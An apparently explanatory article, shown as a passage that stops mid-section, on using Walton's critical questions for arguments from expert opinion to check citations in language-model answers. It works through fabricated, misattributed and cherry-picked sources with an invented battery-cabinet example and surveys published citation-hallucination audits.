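# Checking the authorities a language model cites: Walton's critical questions for arguments from expert opinion

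## The argument from expert opinion, its six questions and what changes when a model cites the expert

An argument from expert opinion supports a claim by citing an expert who holds it. For example, a patient takes a tablet with food because the pharmacist said to, and a jury accepts that a bullet came from a certain gun because a ballistics examiner testified that it did. A language model makes the same kind of argument whenever it supports an answer by citing a named study, institution or specialist.

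Nobody can check everything personally, and courts could hardly work without expert testimony, yet logic textbooks long classed arguments from expert opinion as fallacies, under the name "appeals to authority". In *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997), the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton offered a method for telling reasonable appeals from unreasonable ones. He described the argument as a scheme, a template for a common type of reasoning, and attached critical questions to it. These are standard questions that need good answers if the argument is to keep its force. *Argumentation Schemes*, by Walton, Reed and Macagno, credits the method to Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis. The book lists sixty-five schemes, and writers on the subject usually use expert opinion as the worked example.

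### The scheme

*Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law* (Walton, 2007) repeats the scheme from the 1997 book. E stands for the source, D for the field (S in some of Walton's papers) and A for the claim.

- Major premise: "Source E is an expert in subject domain D containing proposition A." Suppose E is a structural engineer and the claim is about a cracked beam.
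- Minor premise: "E asserts that proposition A (in domain D) is true (false)." The engineer says that the beam will carry the floor.
- Conclusion: "A may plausibly be taken to be true (false)." The owner may go ahead, for now, as if the beam will hold.

The word "plausibly" matters because without it a reader could mistake the argument for a proof. The version in the 2008 compendium leaves it out and ends with "A is true (false)".

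### Why the argument is defeasible

The argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion until contrary information turns up. In a deductive argument, by contrast, new information can undermine the conclusion only by showing that a premise is false. If all whales are mammals and this animal is a whale, then it must be a mammal. In the beam example, both premises can be true and the conclusion can still lose its support. Suppose the engineer is qualified and did say that the beam would hold, but she had the drawings for a different floor.

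Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, traces the difference to an unstated rule that links the premises to the conclusion: if an expert in a field asserts something within that field, it is true. If the rule has no exceptions, the argument is ordinary modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and the conclusion follows with certainty, but the rule is false because experts make mistakes. If the rule allows exceptions, the argument also requires that nobody so far knows of an exception in the case at hand. The conclusion then holds tentatively and lapses if an exception appears. Walton calls this defeasible modus ponens.

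Walton argues that the textbook sentence "If he has a good lawyer then he will be acquitted" is best interpreted with an implied "all else being equal", because the other side may have an even better lawyer. Formal logicians read the sentence strictly. If a man with a good lawyer goes to prison, they conclude that it was false all along, so logic needs no second kind of modus ponens. Walton's reading is more useful to a person who must decide whether to act on an expert's word, because that person has to decide before the outcome can show whether the strict rule was false.

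A claim may also be true even when the argument for it fails. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red under a red lamp. Learning about the lamp removes the reason for thinking the object is red, but it may still be red. Similarly, if a study cited for a drug dose turns out not to exist, the dose may still be correct, but the citation is no longer a reason to believe it.

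Walton reports David Freedman's estimate that about two thirds of the findings published in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. He also reports Moti Mizrahi's argument that an appeal to expert opinion is weak even when its premises are true, because experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi looks only at the bare form "Expert E says that A, therefore A" and ignores the other premises, and he recommends questioning experts rather than deciding in advance whether to trust them. This objection does not refute the accuracy figures. If they held in every field, an expert's word alone would carry very little weight, and the questions about other experts and about evidence would matter most, since they bring in something besides that expert's word.

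### The six questions

The wording below is that of the 1997 book, as Walton reprints it, and the 2008 compendium keeps it almost unchanged.

1. Expertise: "How credible is E as an expert source?" Training, licences, experience and publications count here.
2. Field: "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?" A real expert may be talking about someone else's subject.
3. Opinion: "What did E assert that implies A?" The reader wants E's own words, and the step from those words to A.
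4. Trustworthiness: "Is E personally reliable as a source?" Bias, dishonesty and carelessness all count against E.
5. Consistency: "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" E may stand alone against the rest of the field.
6. Backup evidence: "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" E may have tested the matter, or may be guessing.

*Appeal to Expert Opinion* is about people arguing with people. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002) takes two standard examples from a logic textbook. In the first, a family doctor vouches for a way to get nuclear fusion at room temperature. The argument fails the field question because nuclear fusion is outside the doctor's expertise. In the second, the chairman of the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds testifies to Congress that tobacco is not addictive. He may know a good deal about tobacco, but the argument still fails on trustworthiness,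 because admitting that tobacco is addictive could have ruined his company.

Each question has narrower sub-questions. Godden and Walton (2006), in *Argument from Expert Opinion as Legal Evidence*, list them and compare them with the tests American judges use to decide whether to admit an expert witness. Several match. Judges consider whether a theory has been peer reviewed, which corresponds to a sub-question on the expert's publications, and whether the field generally accepts it, which corresponds to one on consistency. Judges also consider whether an expert has drawn an unfounded conclusion from an accepted premise, but the list has no separate question for that. Still, judges arrived at much of the same list by deciding cases, which is some evidence that it reflects the ways appeals to experts go wrong.

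Later papers reword the questions in ways that make them worse for checking citations. Groza and Indrie (2013), in *Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia*, replace the opinion question with "Does E's testimony imply A?", which assumes that E testified at all. A reader could answer their version of the last question, "Is A supported by evidence?", without opening the source, whereas Walton's wording is about what E relied on. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, shortens the list to a few representative questions, one of which, "Is the expert credible and unbiased?", combines expertise and trustworthiness. That question has no clear answer for a well-qualified toxicologist on a manufacturer's payroll, who would pass Walton's question about expertise but not his question about trustworthiness.

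Researchers have begun to put Walton's questions to models. *TRACE* calls them "pre-packaged cross-examination". In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a judge model matches another model's moral reasoning to one of thirteen schemes, including expert opinion, and then rephrases the stock questions to fit the people and stakes in the dilemma. The instructions forbid the judge from introducing facts from outside the scenario. That rule is sensible for a moral dilemma, but checking citations requires outside facts, because the text of an answer can't establish whether a journal article exists.

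Theorists disagree about whether a question suspends the argument as soon as someone asks it, or only once the asker brings evidence.

### A report of an opinion

In a courtroom, the minor premise, that E asserts A, is easy to establish. The expert testifies under a known name, and the opposing lawyer can cross-examine them. Walton remarks that the content of the testimony is usually not in dispute, because court reporters record it. Godden and Walton contrast this with everyday argument, where someone cites an encyclopedia or a scientific report quoted in the media. The expert is then absent and may be unnamed, so the listener cannot question them.

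A model's answer removes the expert one step further, because the premise "E asserts A" now rests on the model's word. The reader holds a report of an opinion and not the opinion, and the reasoning has two stages:

- The model's answer states that E asserted A. So E asserted A.
- E is an expert in D and asserted A. So A is plausible.

Walton's scheme describes the inference from an expert's assertion to the truth of the claim. When a language model cites the expert, the reader must first infer from the model's report that the expert made the assertion. That inference needs its own support, and if it fails, the expert's qualifications are irrelevant.

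People sometimes misquote papers, but they have normally seen the paper they cite, or at least seen someone else mention it. A language model can cite a paper that does not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references from a range of models, attributes most of the errors to partial recall, in which the model reproduces parts of a real bibliographic record and fills in the rest wrongly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated between 3 and 13% of the web addresses they gave, even when they had real search results.

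So the opinion question, which is often a formality between people, matters most here, and it helps to split it in two. The existence check establishes whether the source exists, and the content check establishes whether it says what the model reports. Walton's narrower questions already cover both. One is whether the arguer gave a reference and whether anyone can verify that E said A. Others are what E said if not exactly A, how the arguer got from there to A, and whether the claim combines a premise from E with one from a different expert. The last of them ends with "Could important qualifications be left out?"

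A catalogue search can often settle whether a cited source exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires the text and someone able to follow it. The first check can't replace the second, because a link that opens on a genuine article in a good journal doesn't show that the article supports the claim.

The other questions keep their meaning when a model cites the expert. Those about expertise and trustworthiness are still about E, and judging the model instead doesn't answer them, since a reliable model can cite a poor source. Some answers don't identify E and cite only "studies" or "experts". Walton counts the unnamed expert among the most common failings of everyday appeals to expert opinion, and a reader can't check the source until somebody supplies a name.

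Experts in court often work for one side, and Walton, drawing on a legal treatise, mentions "selective presentation of evidence" among the resulting problems. The other side can answer with its own expert. Someone reading a model's answer sees only the sources in that answer, and has no opposing side unless they look for one.

### Three faults in a safety-relevant claim

A claim is safety-relevant if acting on it could cause serious harm when it is false. Three invented claims from language model answers serve as examples. The first, from medicine, is that patients with poor kidney function can take the full adult dose of a certain painkiller. The second, from engineering, is that an anchor bolt will carry a given load in a concrete ceiling. The third, from software, is that a code library can safely open files from strangers. A claim about the year the painkiller came on the market is not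 safety-relevant, even if it is wrong. Safety relevance also depends on how the claim is used. The bolt's load matters for safety when someone relies on it to hang an air-conditioning unit, but not when a student calculates it as an exercise.

A fabricated source is a work, an organization or a person's statement that is cited but does not exist. For example, the painkiller answer might cite a dosing guideline that a real kidney society never issued.

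Published counts of fabricated citations depend heavily on what is counted as fabrication. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for verifying references, treats a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details: title, authors, address or identifier, venue and year. Read literally, that includes a real article with the wrong year. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* classed 58.3% of the hallucinated citations it found as "probable real" works, 31% as near misses, 4.7% as "distant chimeras" only loosely inspired by real work, and 6.0% as outright fabrications. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites Ansari, a researcher who hand-coded 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and classed 66% as total fabrications. These two sets of figures are compatible because *How LLMs Cite and Why It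 Matters* classified everything that had gone wrong in models' output, while Ansari started from citations already identified as fabricated in finished papers.

The narrow definition is better for a safety check. If the year is wrong but only one real article fits the rest of the reference, the reference is garbled but the source exists, so the checker should go on to read the article. If no single work matches the description, the source is fabricated, and that includes chimeras. The choice of definition affects some models much more than others. Chimeras made up 37% of the hallucinated citations from GPT-5-mini and 29% of those from GPT-5-nano, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model in the audit.

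A misattributed claim is one that the answer credits to a real source that does not make it, or makes it only with qualifications that the model dropped. For example, the bolt answer might cite a load figure from a real test report but leave out that the figure holds for uncracked concrete. Dropping a qualification is more dangerous than inventing a claim outright, because a reader who checks the source quickly will find the number there. An invented sentence credited to a real paper is also a misattributed claim, but an invented conference remark credited to a real engineer is a fabricated source, because the remark itself is the cited source and it was never made.

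Cherry-picked support consists of real, accurately reported sources, chosen so that contrary ones are left out. The software answer might cite two security reviews that found no flaw in the library and omit a later advisory describing how a crafted file takes over the machine. Every citation passes both the existence check and the content check, so a checker who goes through them one at a time will not find the omission. The checker does not need to show intent, because the omission is equally dangerous if the search tool happened to return the two reviews first.

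### Which question should expose which fault

If the questions work on models as they do on people, the existence check should directly expose fabricated sources, the content check misattributed claims, and the consistency question cherry-picked support. The other questions should give hints of these faults at best. The questions about expertise, field and trustworthiness mainly catch a different problem, a source that is real and accurately reported but deserves little weight, such as the tobacco chairman. None of the six tests whether the model used the source to reach its answer or added it afterwards.

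The consistency question can also mislead. A fabricated source attached to a true and widely accepted claim easily passes it, so a checker who only compares the claim with what experts generally hold will approve the invented reference. In the table, "yes" means that an honest attempt to answer the question should normally reveal the fault, and "hint" means that it might reveal it by luck.

| Question | Fabricated source | Misattributed claim | Cherry-picked support |
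|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hint: a search for E's record may find no such person or body | No | No |
| Field | No | Hint: a claim far from E's subject may not be E's claim | No |
| Opinion: existence check | Yes | No | No |
| Opinion: content check | Does not arise: there is no text to read | Yes | Hint: the source may itself discuss contrary work |
| Trustworthiness | No | No | Hint: all the cited sources may share a funder |
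| Consistency | No, if other experts accept the claim | Hint: without its qualification the claim may clash with other experts | Yes |
| Backup evidence | Hint: no data or method turns up | Hint: the data may cover a narrower case than the claim | Hint: several sources may rest on one set of data |

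## Breaking a model's answer into arguments that can be questioned

Walton's questions apply to one argument at a time, but a model's answer usually contains several, mixed with claims that have no source. The checker first has to separate these arguments by finding the claims that matter for safety, matching each one to its source, filling in E, D, A and the words E is said to have used, and writing down the premises that the answer leaves unstated.

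The example from here on is invented, including every name in it. A building manager asks an AI assistant whether a 50 kWh lithium-ion battery cabinet can go in an indoor storeroom. The assistant replies in seven sentences, with its citation markers shown here as letters.

1. The cabinet may be installed indoors without extra ventilation.
2. Studies show that healthy cells release almost no gas.
3. If a cell fails, the gas escapes through the gaps around an ordinary door before it can ignite (a).
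4. The Calder Fire Institute's guideline states that "battery cabinets may be installed indoors without mechanical ventilation" (b).
5. Cabinets of this type have passed fire tests without exploding (c, d, e).
6. They need only a yearly inspection.
7. Many small businesses now own one.

In the assistant's reference list, (a) is "Gas Dispersal from Indoor Battery Cabinets", a 2023 journal paper by an engineer, D. Oravec. (b) is the institute's guideline, and (c), (d) and (e) are test reports from three laboratories.

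### Finding the claims that matter for safety

The easiest starting point is what the reader will do. The manager will install the cabinet and leave out the fan, so sentence 1 is the claim he acts on, and sentences 2 to 5 are the reasons for it. Sentence 6 leads to a separate action, inspecting the cabinet only once a year, which could also cause harm. We can drop sentence 7. Sentences 1, 2 and 6 have no citation, but they stay on the list because a missing source doesn't make a claim less dangerous.

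Automatic filters can lose such claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models support clinical answers with quotations. Their program splits an answer into sentences, discards any shorter than 15 characters and has a model pick out those that state a clinical claim. The length limit removes fragments, but it would also remove "It is safe." *ReportBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research reports, usefully has a model list uncited factual claims separately, but its prompt excludes common knowledge. A model could skip sentence 2 for that reason, even though a widely held belief about batteries can be wrong.

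Long sentences often need splitting, because a checker who gives one verdict on the whole sentence may not notice which part lacks support. Zhang and colleagues found that the quotations attached to Claude Opus 5's claims fully supported 59.3% of claims under 25 words and 28.1% of those with 35 words or more.

### Attaching each claim to its source

Each pair consists of one statement and one source, so sentence 5 produces three pairs. The extraction prompt in *Med-V1* (2026), a project on checking biomedical citations, likewise tells a model to replace each marker with the full entry from the reference list and repeat the claim once for every citation. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, also divides a sentence that has several citations, so that each source has to support only its own part.

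A program can do much of this without a language model. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) wrote a parser for Markdown, a plain-text format that models use for their reports. The parser tidies the spacing and removes blocks of computer code, whose brackets could be mistaken for citations. It then builds a tree of the document's elements and collects every numbered reference, footnote and link, expanding a range such as "1–3" into three citations. Finally, it divides the text into sentences and assigns citations to them. The same text should produce the same pairs of sentences and citations on every run, which is an advantage over asking a model. However, if an answer says "according to the WHO" without a link, the parser won't detect a citation.

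The parser also needs a rule for sentences without a citation marker. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage, because models often give one reference for several related claims.

In the cabinet answer, this rule assigns Oravec's paper to sentences 1 and 2 as well as sentence 3. But sentence 1 is the assistant's own conclusion from everything it cites, and the assistant never attributed it to Oravec. If the paper doesn't contain that conclusion, the checker will record a misattribution that the assistant did not make. Sentence 2 refers to "studies" without naming any, and assigning Oravec's paper to it hides that omission. Wrong pairings like these can also lower a model's measured accuracy, which Onweller and colleagues put at 39–77% for frontier models.

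*ResearcherBench* (2025), another benchmark for AI research systems, uses a stricter rule that assigns a source to a claim only if a marker directly follows it. Here the rule correctly leaves sentences 1 and 2 without a source, but it would miss a reference that the writer intended for a whole paragraph.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters. In their scheme, a citation covers the nearest *k* claim sentences before it, stopping at the previous citation. Raising *k* from 1 to 5 increased the share of GPT-4.1-mini's claims covered by citations from 49.6% to 86.3%, with no change to the answers themselves. For eleven of the fourteen models the difference was at most 2.5 percentage points, but the researchers had prompted every model to put a citation after each claim. Without that instruction, coverage would probably depend more on the rule.

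In one answer, about a woman with diabetes, GPT-4.1-mini put all five citations after the last sentence, which recommends a dietitian. Applying those citations to the earlier sentences too would pair the advice on statins with all five sources, even if only one discusses statins. A checker that requires every source to support the advice would then reject it even if it was sound. If one supporting source is enough, the advice has five chances to pass.

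Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level reports, assign sources by meaning instead of position. A model finds the earlier sentences that a given sentence *s* depends on, and *s* inherits their citations:

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

C(s) is the set of citations attached to *s* itself, r₁, r₂, … are the earlier sentences it depends on, and V(s) is the set of sources to check. In the paper's example, a report cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency in laboratories. Two later sentences inherit that citation: the next one, which credits the gain to layered materials, and one in the following paragraph, which is about solar farms needing less land. The inherited source is only candidate evidence, and the claim fails if the source doesn't support it.

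The final sentence, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane, has no recoverable source, so *DEER* does not check it against external evidence. But it is the most likely of the four sentences to get somebody hurt, so a safety check should keep it and record that no source was found.

Assigning citations by meaning still requires a model's judgment. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, use the same approach as one step in tracing errors through AI research systems. Their whole method matched human annotators' labels for 76% of 50 sentences. That figure covers several judgments besides assigning citations, but it is low enough that a person should review the citations assigned to any safety-relevant claim.

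The safest practice is to apply the strict rule first, then add the likely links and mark them "inferred". If an inferred pair later fails the content check, the checker has found an uncited claim rather than a misattributed one.

### Filling in the source, the field and the claim

The cabinet answer contains five explicit pairs, and the three test reports share a row in the table.

| Pair | E (source) | D (field) | A (claim) | Words E is said to have used |
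|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with (a) | D. Oravec, engineer | Gas release from batteries | Gas from a failed cell escapes through door gaps before it can ignite | None quoted |
| 4 with (b) | Calder Fire Institute | Fire safety in buildings | Battery cabinets may be installed indoors without mechanical ventilation | The claim itself, in quotation marks |
| 5 with (c), (d) and (e) | Three test laboratories | Fire testing | The cabinet that the laboratory tested did not explode | None quoted; "passed" is the assistant's word |

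The last column matters because a paraphrase can change a claim without anyone noticing. If the assistant quotes nothing, the checker leaves that column blank so that the source's own words can be added later.

Oravec's paper could count as an expert's opinion or as direct evidence, depending on what the reader relies on. If the assistant had given the gas measurements and reasoned from them, the argument would fit another of Walton's schemes, the argument from evidence to a hypothesis. But the manager gets only the finding and has to trust the person who reached it, so the checker should treat it as expert opinion. The checker can still ask for the measurements under the backup evidence question.

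The test reports need more care. Each laboratory can vouch for the cabinet it tested, but the assistant generalized from those cabinets to "cabinets of this type." That generalization is an argument from example, and the laboratories' expertise doesn't support it.

An institution can be E if it issued the statement in its own name. The checker should record the document and its edition, because a guideline that the institute adopted carries the institute's authority, unlike a staff member's conference talk. Walton's *Appeal to Expert Opinion* also distinguishes authority based on knowledge from the authority to give orders. A regulator that permits a cabinet makes it legal to install but does not necessarily judge it safe. The checker has to establish which kind of authority the guideline has before using it as an expert's opinion.

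When an answer uses the phrase "studies show", the checker leaves E blank and asks for a name. If the assistant then supplies one, the checker should record that it did so on request, since the assistant may have found the study only after writing the answer. "Experts agree" is a claim about the whole field. Walton and his co-authors treat it as a separate scheme, an appeal to popular opinion among experts. A single expert's paper can't establish that claim, so it needs evidence about the field, such as a survey or a joint statement.

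Models have had difficulty recognizing these kinds of argument. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2025) gave seven models 686 arguments from the debating site Kialo and asked which of seven schemes each one used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a macro F1 of 0.65. This score accounts for both missed and false identifications, averaged over the schemes, and a perfect score is 1. With only four schemes to choose from, the best score on human arguments was 0.72, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.00 on machine-generated arguments. The machine-generated arguments spelled out their premises, with phrases such as "is an expert in neuroscience", which ordinary answers rarely do.

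Expert opinion was the second most misclassified scheme in the Kialo arguments, and models mostly confused it with argument from example or from consequences. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that the expert's claim often contains another argument. "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" appeals to an institution, but it also implies that people should wear masks because they do good. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, a checker who uses a model to find appeals to experts should also search the answer for phrases like "according to".

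### Writing down the unstated premises

Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory, numbers each statement by what it supports and writes out the link between premise and conclusion as a premise of its own. Applied to the guideline, with Walton's questions attached, the result is:

- **1.** This cabinet may be installed indoors without mechanical ventilation.
  - **1.1** An expert body, the Calder Fire Institute, asserts this.
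    - **1.1.1a** The institute is an expert in the fire safety of battery cabinets (expertise, field).
    - **1.1.1b** The guideline shows that the institute asserts it, and of a cabinet and room like these (opinion).
  - **1.1′** If the institute asserts it, that is a reason to accept it for now.
    - **1.1′.1a** The institute is reliable (trustworthiness).
    - **1.1′.1b** It can supply evidence (backup evidence).
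    - **1.1′.1c** Other experts agree (consistency).

The assistant gave only the conclusion, the institute's name and a quotation, and left the manager to assume the rest. In the layout, a bad answer to a question under 1.1 means there may be no expert assertion at all, while a bad answer under 1.1′ means there is one but it deserves less weight.

Gaps of this size are common. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAR, an engine that reconstructs arguments automatically, and Arguinas, a dataset made by running GAAR on 3,175 texts. On average, the texts left 41% of the reconstructed premises unstated.

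GAAR first looks for fallacies and then has a model write out the premises and conclusion. The model translates these into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows and removes premises that aren't needed to prove it. A model then translates the result back into English and judges it for accuracy, completeness and parsimony (the absence of unnecessary premises). If the reconstruction fails, GAAR tries again using the criticism.

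The conclusion followed from the premises in 100% of GAAR's reconstructions, compared with 59.2% when the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked from a prompt alone. Validity alone is a weak test, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, the conclusion is true". Staying faithful to the original text is harder. When a model compared the reconstructions in pairs, GAAR beat GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting in only 51% of the decided cases, and the judging model was right about 89% of the time. A version of GAAR that used Walton's schemes did slightly worse than one that used four general types of argument. These figures are averages over many kinds of argument, so they don't show how well GAAR handles arguments from expert opinion.

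GAAR adds a strict conditional premise to arguments that follow Walton's schemes to make them deductively valid. For arguments from expert opinion, that premise brings back the false rule that whatever an expert asserts is true, so the checker should keep treating an expert's assertion as a reason to accept the claim for now.

Ryu and colleagues also found that reconstructions often make a premise too general. For example, "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" can become "All medicines reduce cold symptoms", which is easy to refute but is not what the writer meant. The same mistake with the cabinet would be to write that everything a fire institute publishes is correct. The assistant's argument depends only on this institute being right about ventilation for this cabinet, so the checker should test that narrower premise.

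## Does the cited source exist?

After writing out the pairs, the checker turns to the opinion question and first checks whether the cited source exists. This check is quick, and the other questions depend on it.

### Looking up a source

1. Search for the title. Put it in quotation marks and try a scholarly catalogue such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or Google Scholar.
2. Compare the authors and the year. One wrong detail usually means a garbled reference to a real work. If nothing has the right title, search for the first author together with two or three unusual words from the title.
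3. Resolve the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's record. Read the title on the page that opens, because a code can be genuine and belong to another paper.
4. Search outside scholarly databases. Guidelines, standards and test reports are often missing from them, so try the issuing body's own website, a general web search and a web archive.

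A DOI that fails is weaker evidence that the cited paper doesn't exist than it may seem, because models also give wrong DOIs for real papers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. The models gave the correct DOI in 75.5% of cases, left it out in 16.0% and got it wrong in the rest.

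### Scoring a match

Programs carry out the first two steps by scoring how closely a citation resembles a catalogue record. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the engineer M. Z. Naser used this score:

score = 100 × (0.6*T* + 0.2*A* + 0.2*Y*)

*T* is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. *A* is the overlap between the authors' surnames. *Y* is agreement on the year, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise in the example below. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. In his main results, Naser counts everything below 80 as hallucinated.

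For its claim about door gaps, the assistant cited D. Oravec, "Gas Dispersal from Indoor Battery Cabinets", 2023. Suppose a catalogue lists a 2023 paper by Oravec called "Gas Dispersal from Indoor Battery Cabinets: Measurements in a Closed Storeroom". The titles share six words and contain eleven different words between them, so *T* is 6/11, or 0.545. The author and year match, so the score is 100 × (0.327 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 72.7. The match is only "probable", although the assistant's only error was dropping the subtitle.

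Other records would give other results:

| Record in the catalogue | *T* | *A* | *Y* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full title with subtitle, Oravec, 2023 | 0.545 | 1 | 1 | 72.7 | Probable |
| "Gas Dispersal from Outdoor Battery Cabinets", Oravec, 2023 | 0.714 | 1 | 1 | 82.9 | Confirmed |
| Same title as cited, Oravec, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80.0 | Confirmed |
| Same title as cited, another author, 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.0 | Hallucinated |

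By this score, a paper about outdoor cabinets, where gas disperses into the open air, counts as a match and ranks above the paper the assistant probably meant, because one changed word lowers the score less than a missing subtitle does. A score like this works for counting thousands of references, but for a safety-relevant claim, somebody should read the matched record, whatever its score.

### How often models fabricate references from memory

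Naser asked ten models, without web search, for references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Of the 69,557 citations they produced, 41.7% had no confirmed match. The share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and by field from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Newer models did not always do better. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. Naser left out the largest models and those built for long reasoning.

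Many of these "hallucinated" citations refer to real works. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations from each score band. It found all 75 of the confirmed ones, 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those that scored below 65. If probable matches count as real, the overall hallucination rate drops from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the range across models becomes 9.3% to 23.8%. Counting them this way is closer to the narrow definition of fabrication that suits a safety check.

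The rates also depended on the wording of the request. When Naser asked for recent work, 74.1% of citations lacked a confirmed match, compared with 55.0% when he asked for the most important papers on the topic. If these two kinds of request produced all the citations, the overall rate would fall between those figures, but it was 41.7%.

The prompts in the paper's appendix suggest an explanation. Besides asking for papers from memory, Naser gave the models lists of candidate papers and told them to pick five and add nothing. Those picks count towards the 69,557, and nearly all of them presumably exist. The wording about recent or important papers appears only in the requests for papers from memory, so 74.1% and 55.0% almost certainly apply only to those requests. Naser doesn't report how many of the citations came from memory and how many from lists. If the two wordings produced equal numbers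 of citations and every pick from a list was real, about 45,000 citations came from memory, and roughly 27% of those scored below 65. That rough figure is more relevant than 17.4% for a reader whose assistant has no search tool.

The lists may also distort the ranking of models. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 citations in total, about half as many as most of the others. If it recalled few papers but picked as many from the lists as the other models did, those picks would lower its rate even if its recall was no better.

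Naser also put the same topics to the models with instructions not to cite any papers, authors or references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers. He concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instructions. People often get citations they didn't ask for, as the building manager did, and the test doesn't measure how many of those are fabricated.

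### Agreement and repetition as filters

Naser tested two ways to pick out real references without a catalogue. One is to give several models the same request and keep the titles that more than one gives. Only 16.5% of titles from a single model had a match, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more. The other is to ask one model three times and keep the citations that it repeats. Of the citations that appeared once, 28.6% had a match, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

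Both filters work because a model that makes up a reference tends to make up a different one each time, whereas a well-known paper is cited repeatedly. The figures may overstate how well the first filter works, because models that choose from the same list will often agree on a real paper, and it isn't clear whether Naser excluded those cases.

Even at 95.6%, about one title in 23 has no match, and the filters also reject real works. One in six of the titles that only one model gave did exist. Only one model might cite a specialised test report, so failing the filter is a reason to search harder for it. Looking up five sources takes less effort than running three models. Agreement between models that a paper exists also doesn't show that experts agree with it.

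### Models that search the web

Language models with search tools fabricate sources less often, but they still do it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that ten commercial systems, all with access to search, made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. The researchers requested each address and, if no page loaded, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They classed the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the address as hallucinated if it didn't.

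The two research agents in the study, which run many searches and write long reports, hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models that answered with a simple search. But Google's agent, with a rate of 13.3%, accounts for most of that gap. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were composing addresses and not copying them from search results.

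The researchers call their figures lower bounds, but that is doubtful because the archive has never saved some real pages, and these count as hallucinated once they go offline. The researchers did leave out pages that refused access to automated visitors, and when they tried a sample in a real browser, 99.7% were live. Many academic publishers block programs in this way, so a checking tool that treats a refusal as a missing page will raise false alarms over some of the best sources.

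In a second test, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.2% of 168,021 addresses were dead for any reason. Claude's share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare, where a wrong answer is more likely to injure someone. When the researchers gave the three models a tool for testing addresses, dead links fell below 1%. GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged. When a model replaces a dead link with a live one, it changes its source after writing the claim, so the new source needs its own content check.

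A link can work even when the reference beside it is wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for those from 2025 and 2026, which suggests that search does not fully make up for gaps in the models' memory.

Some mistakes were isolated, such as a wrong page number. In others, the author, title and journal were all wrong because the model had returned the record of a different paper. This second kind is worse for a checker who only confirms that the cited paper exists, since the substituted paper is real and passes the check. When the researchers had the models correct their references against records fetched by identifier, the share of references with no errors rose to 78.3%.

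Agents built for research can do even better. *BizSage* (2026) presents a research agent for business studies and reports that none of the agent's 894 references were fabricated, compared with five from InternAgent-1.5 and two from EvoScientist, both rival agents. The counts come from BizSage's own developers. About 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields, which the existence check can't detect.

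### Fabricated references in published papers

Several people handle a reference before it appears in a journal, so a checker might take its publication as proof that the cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

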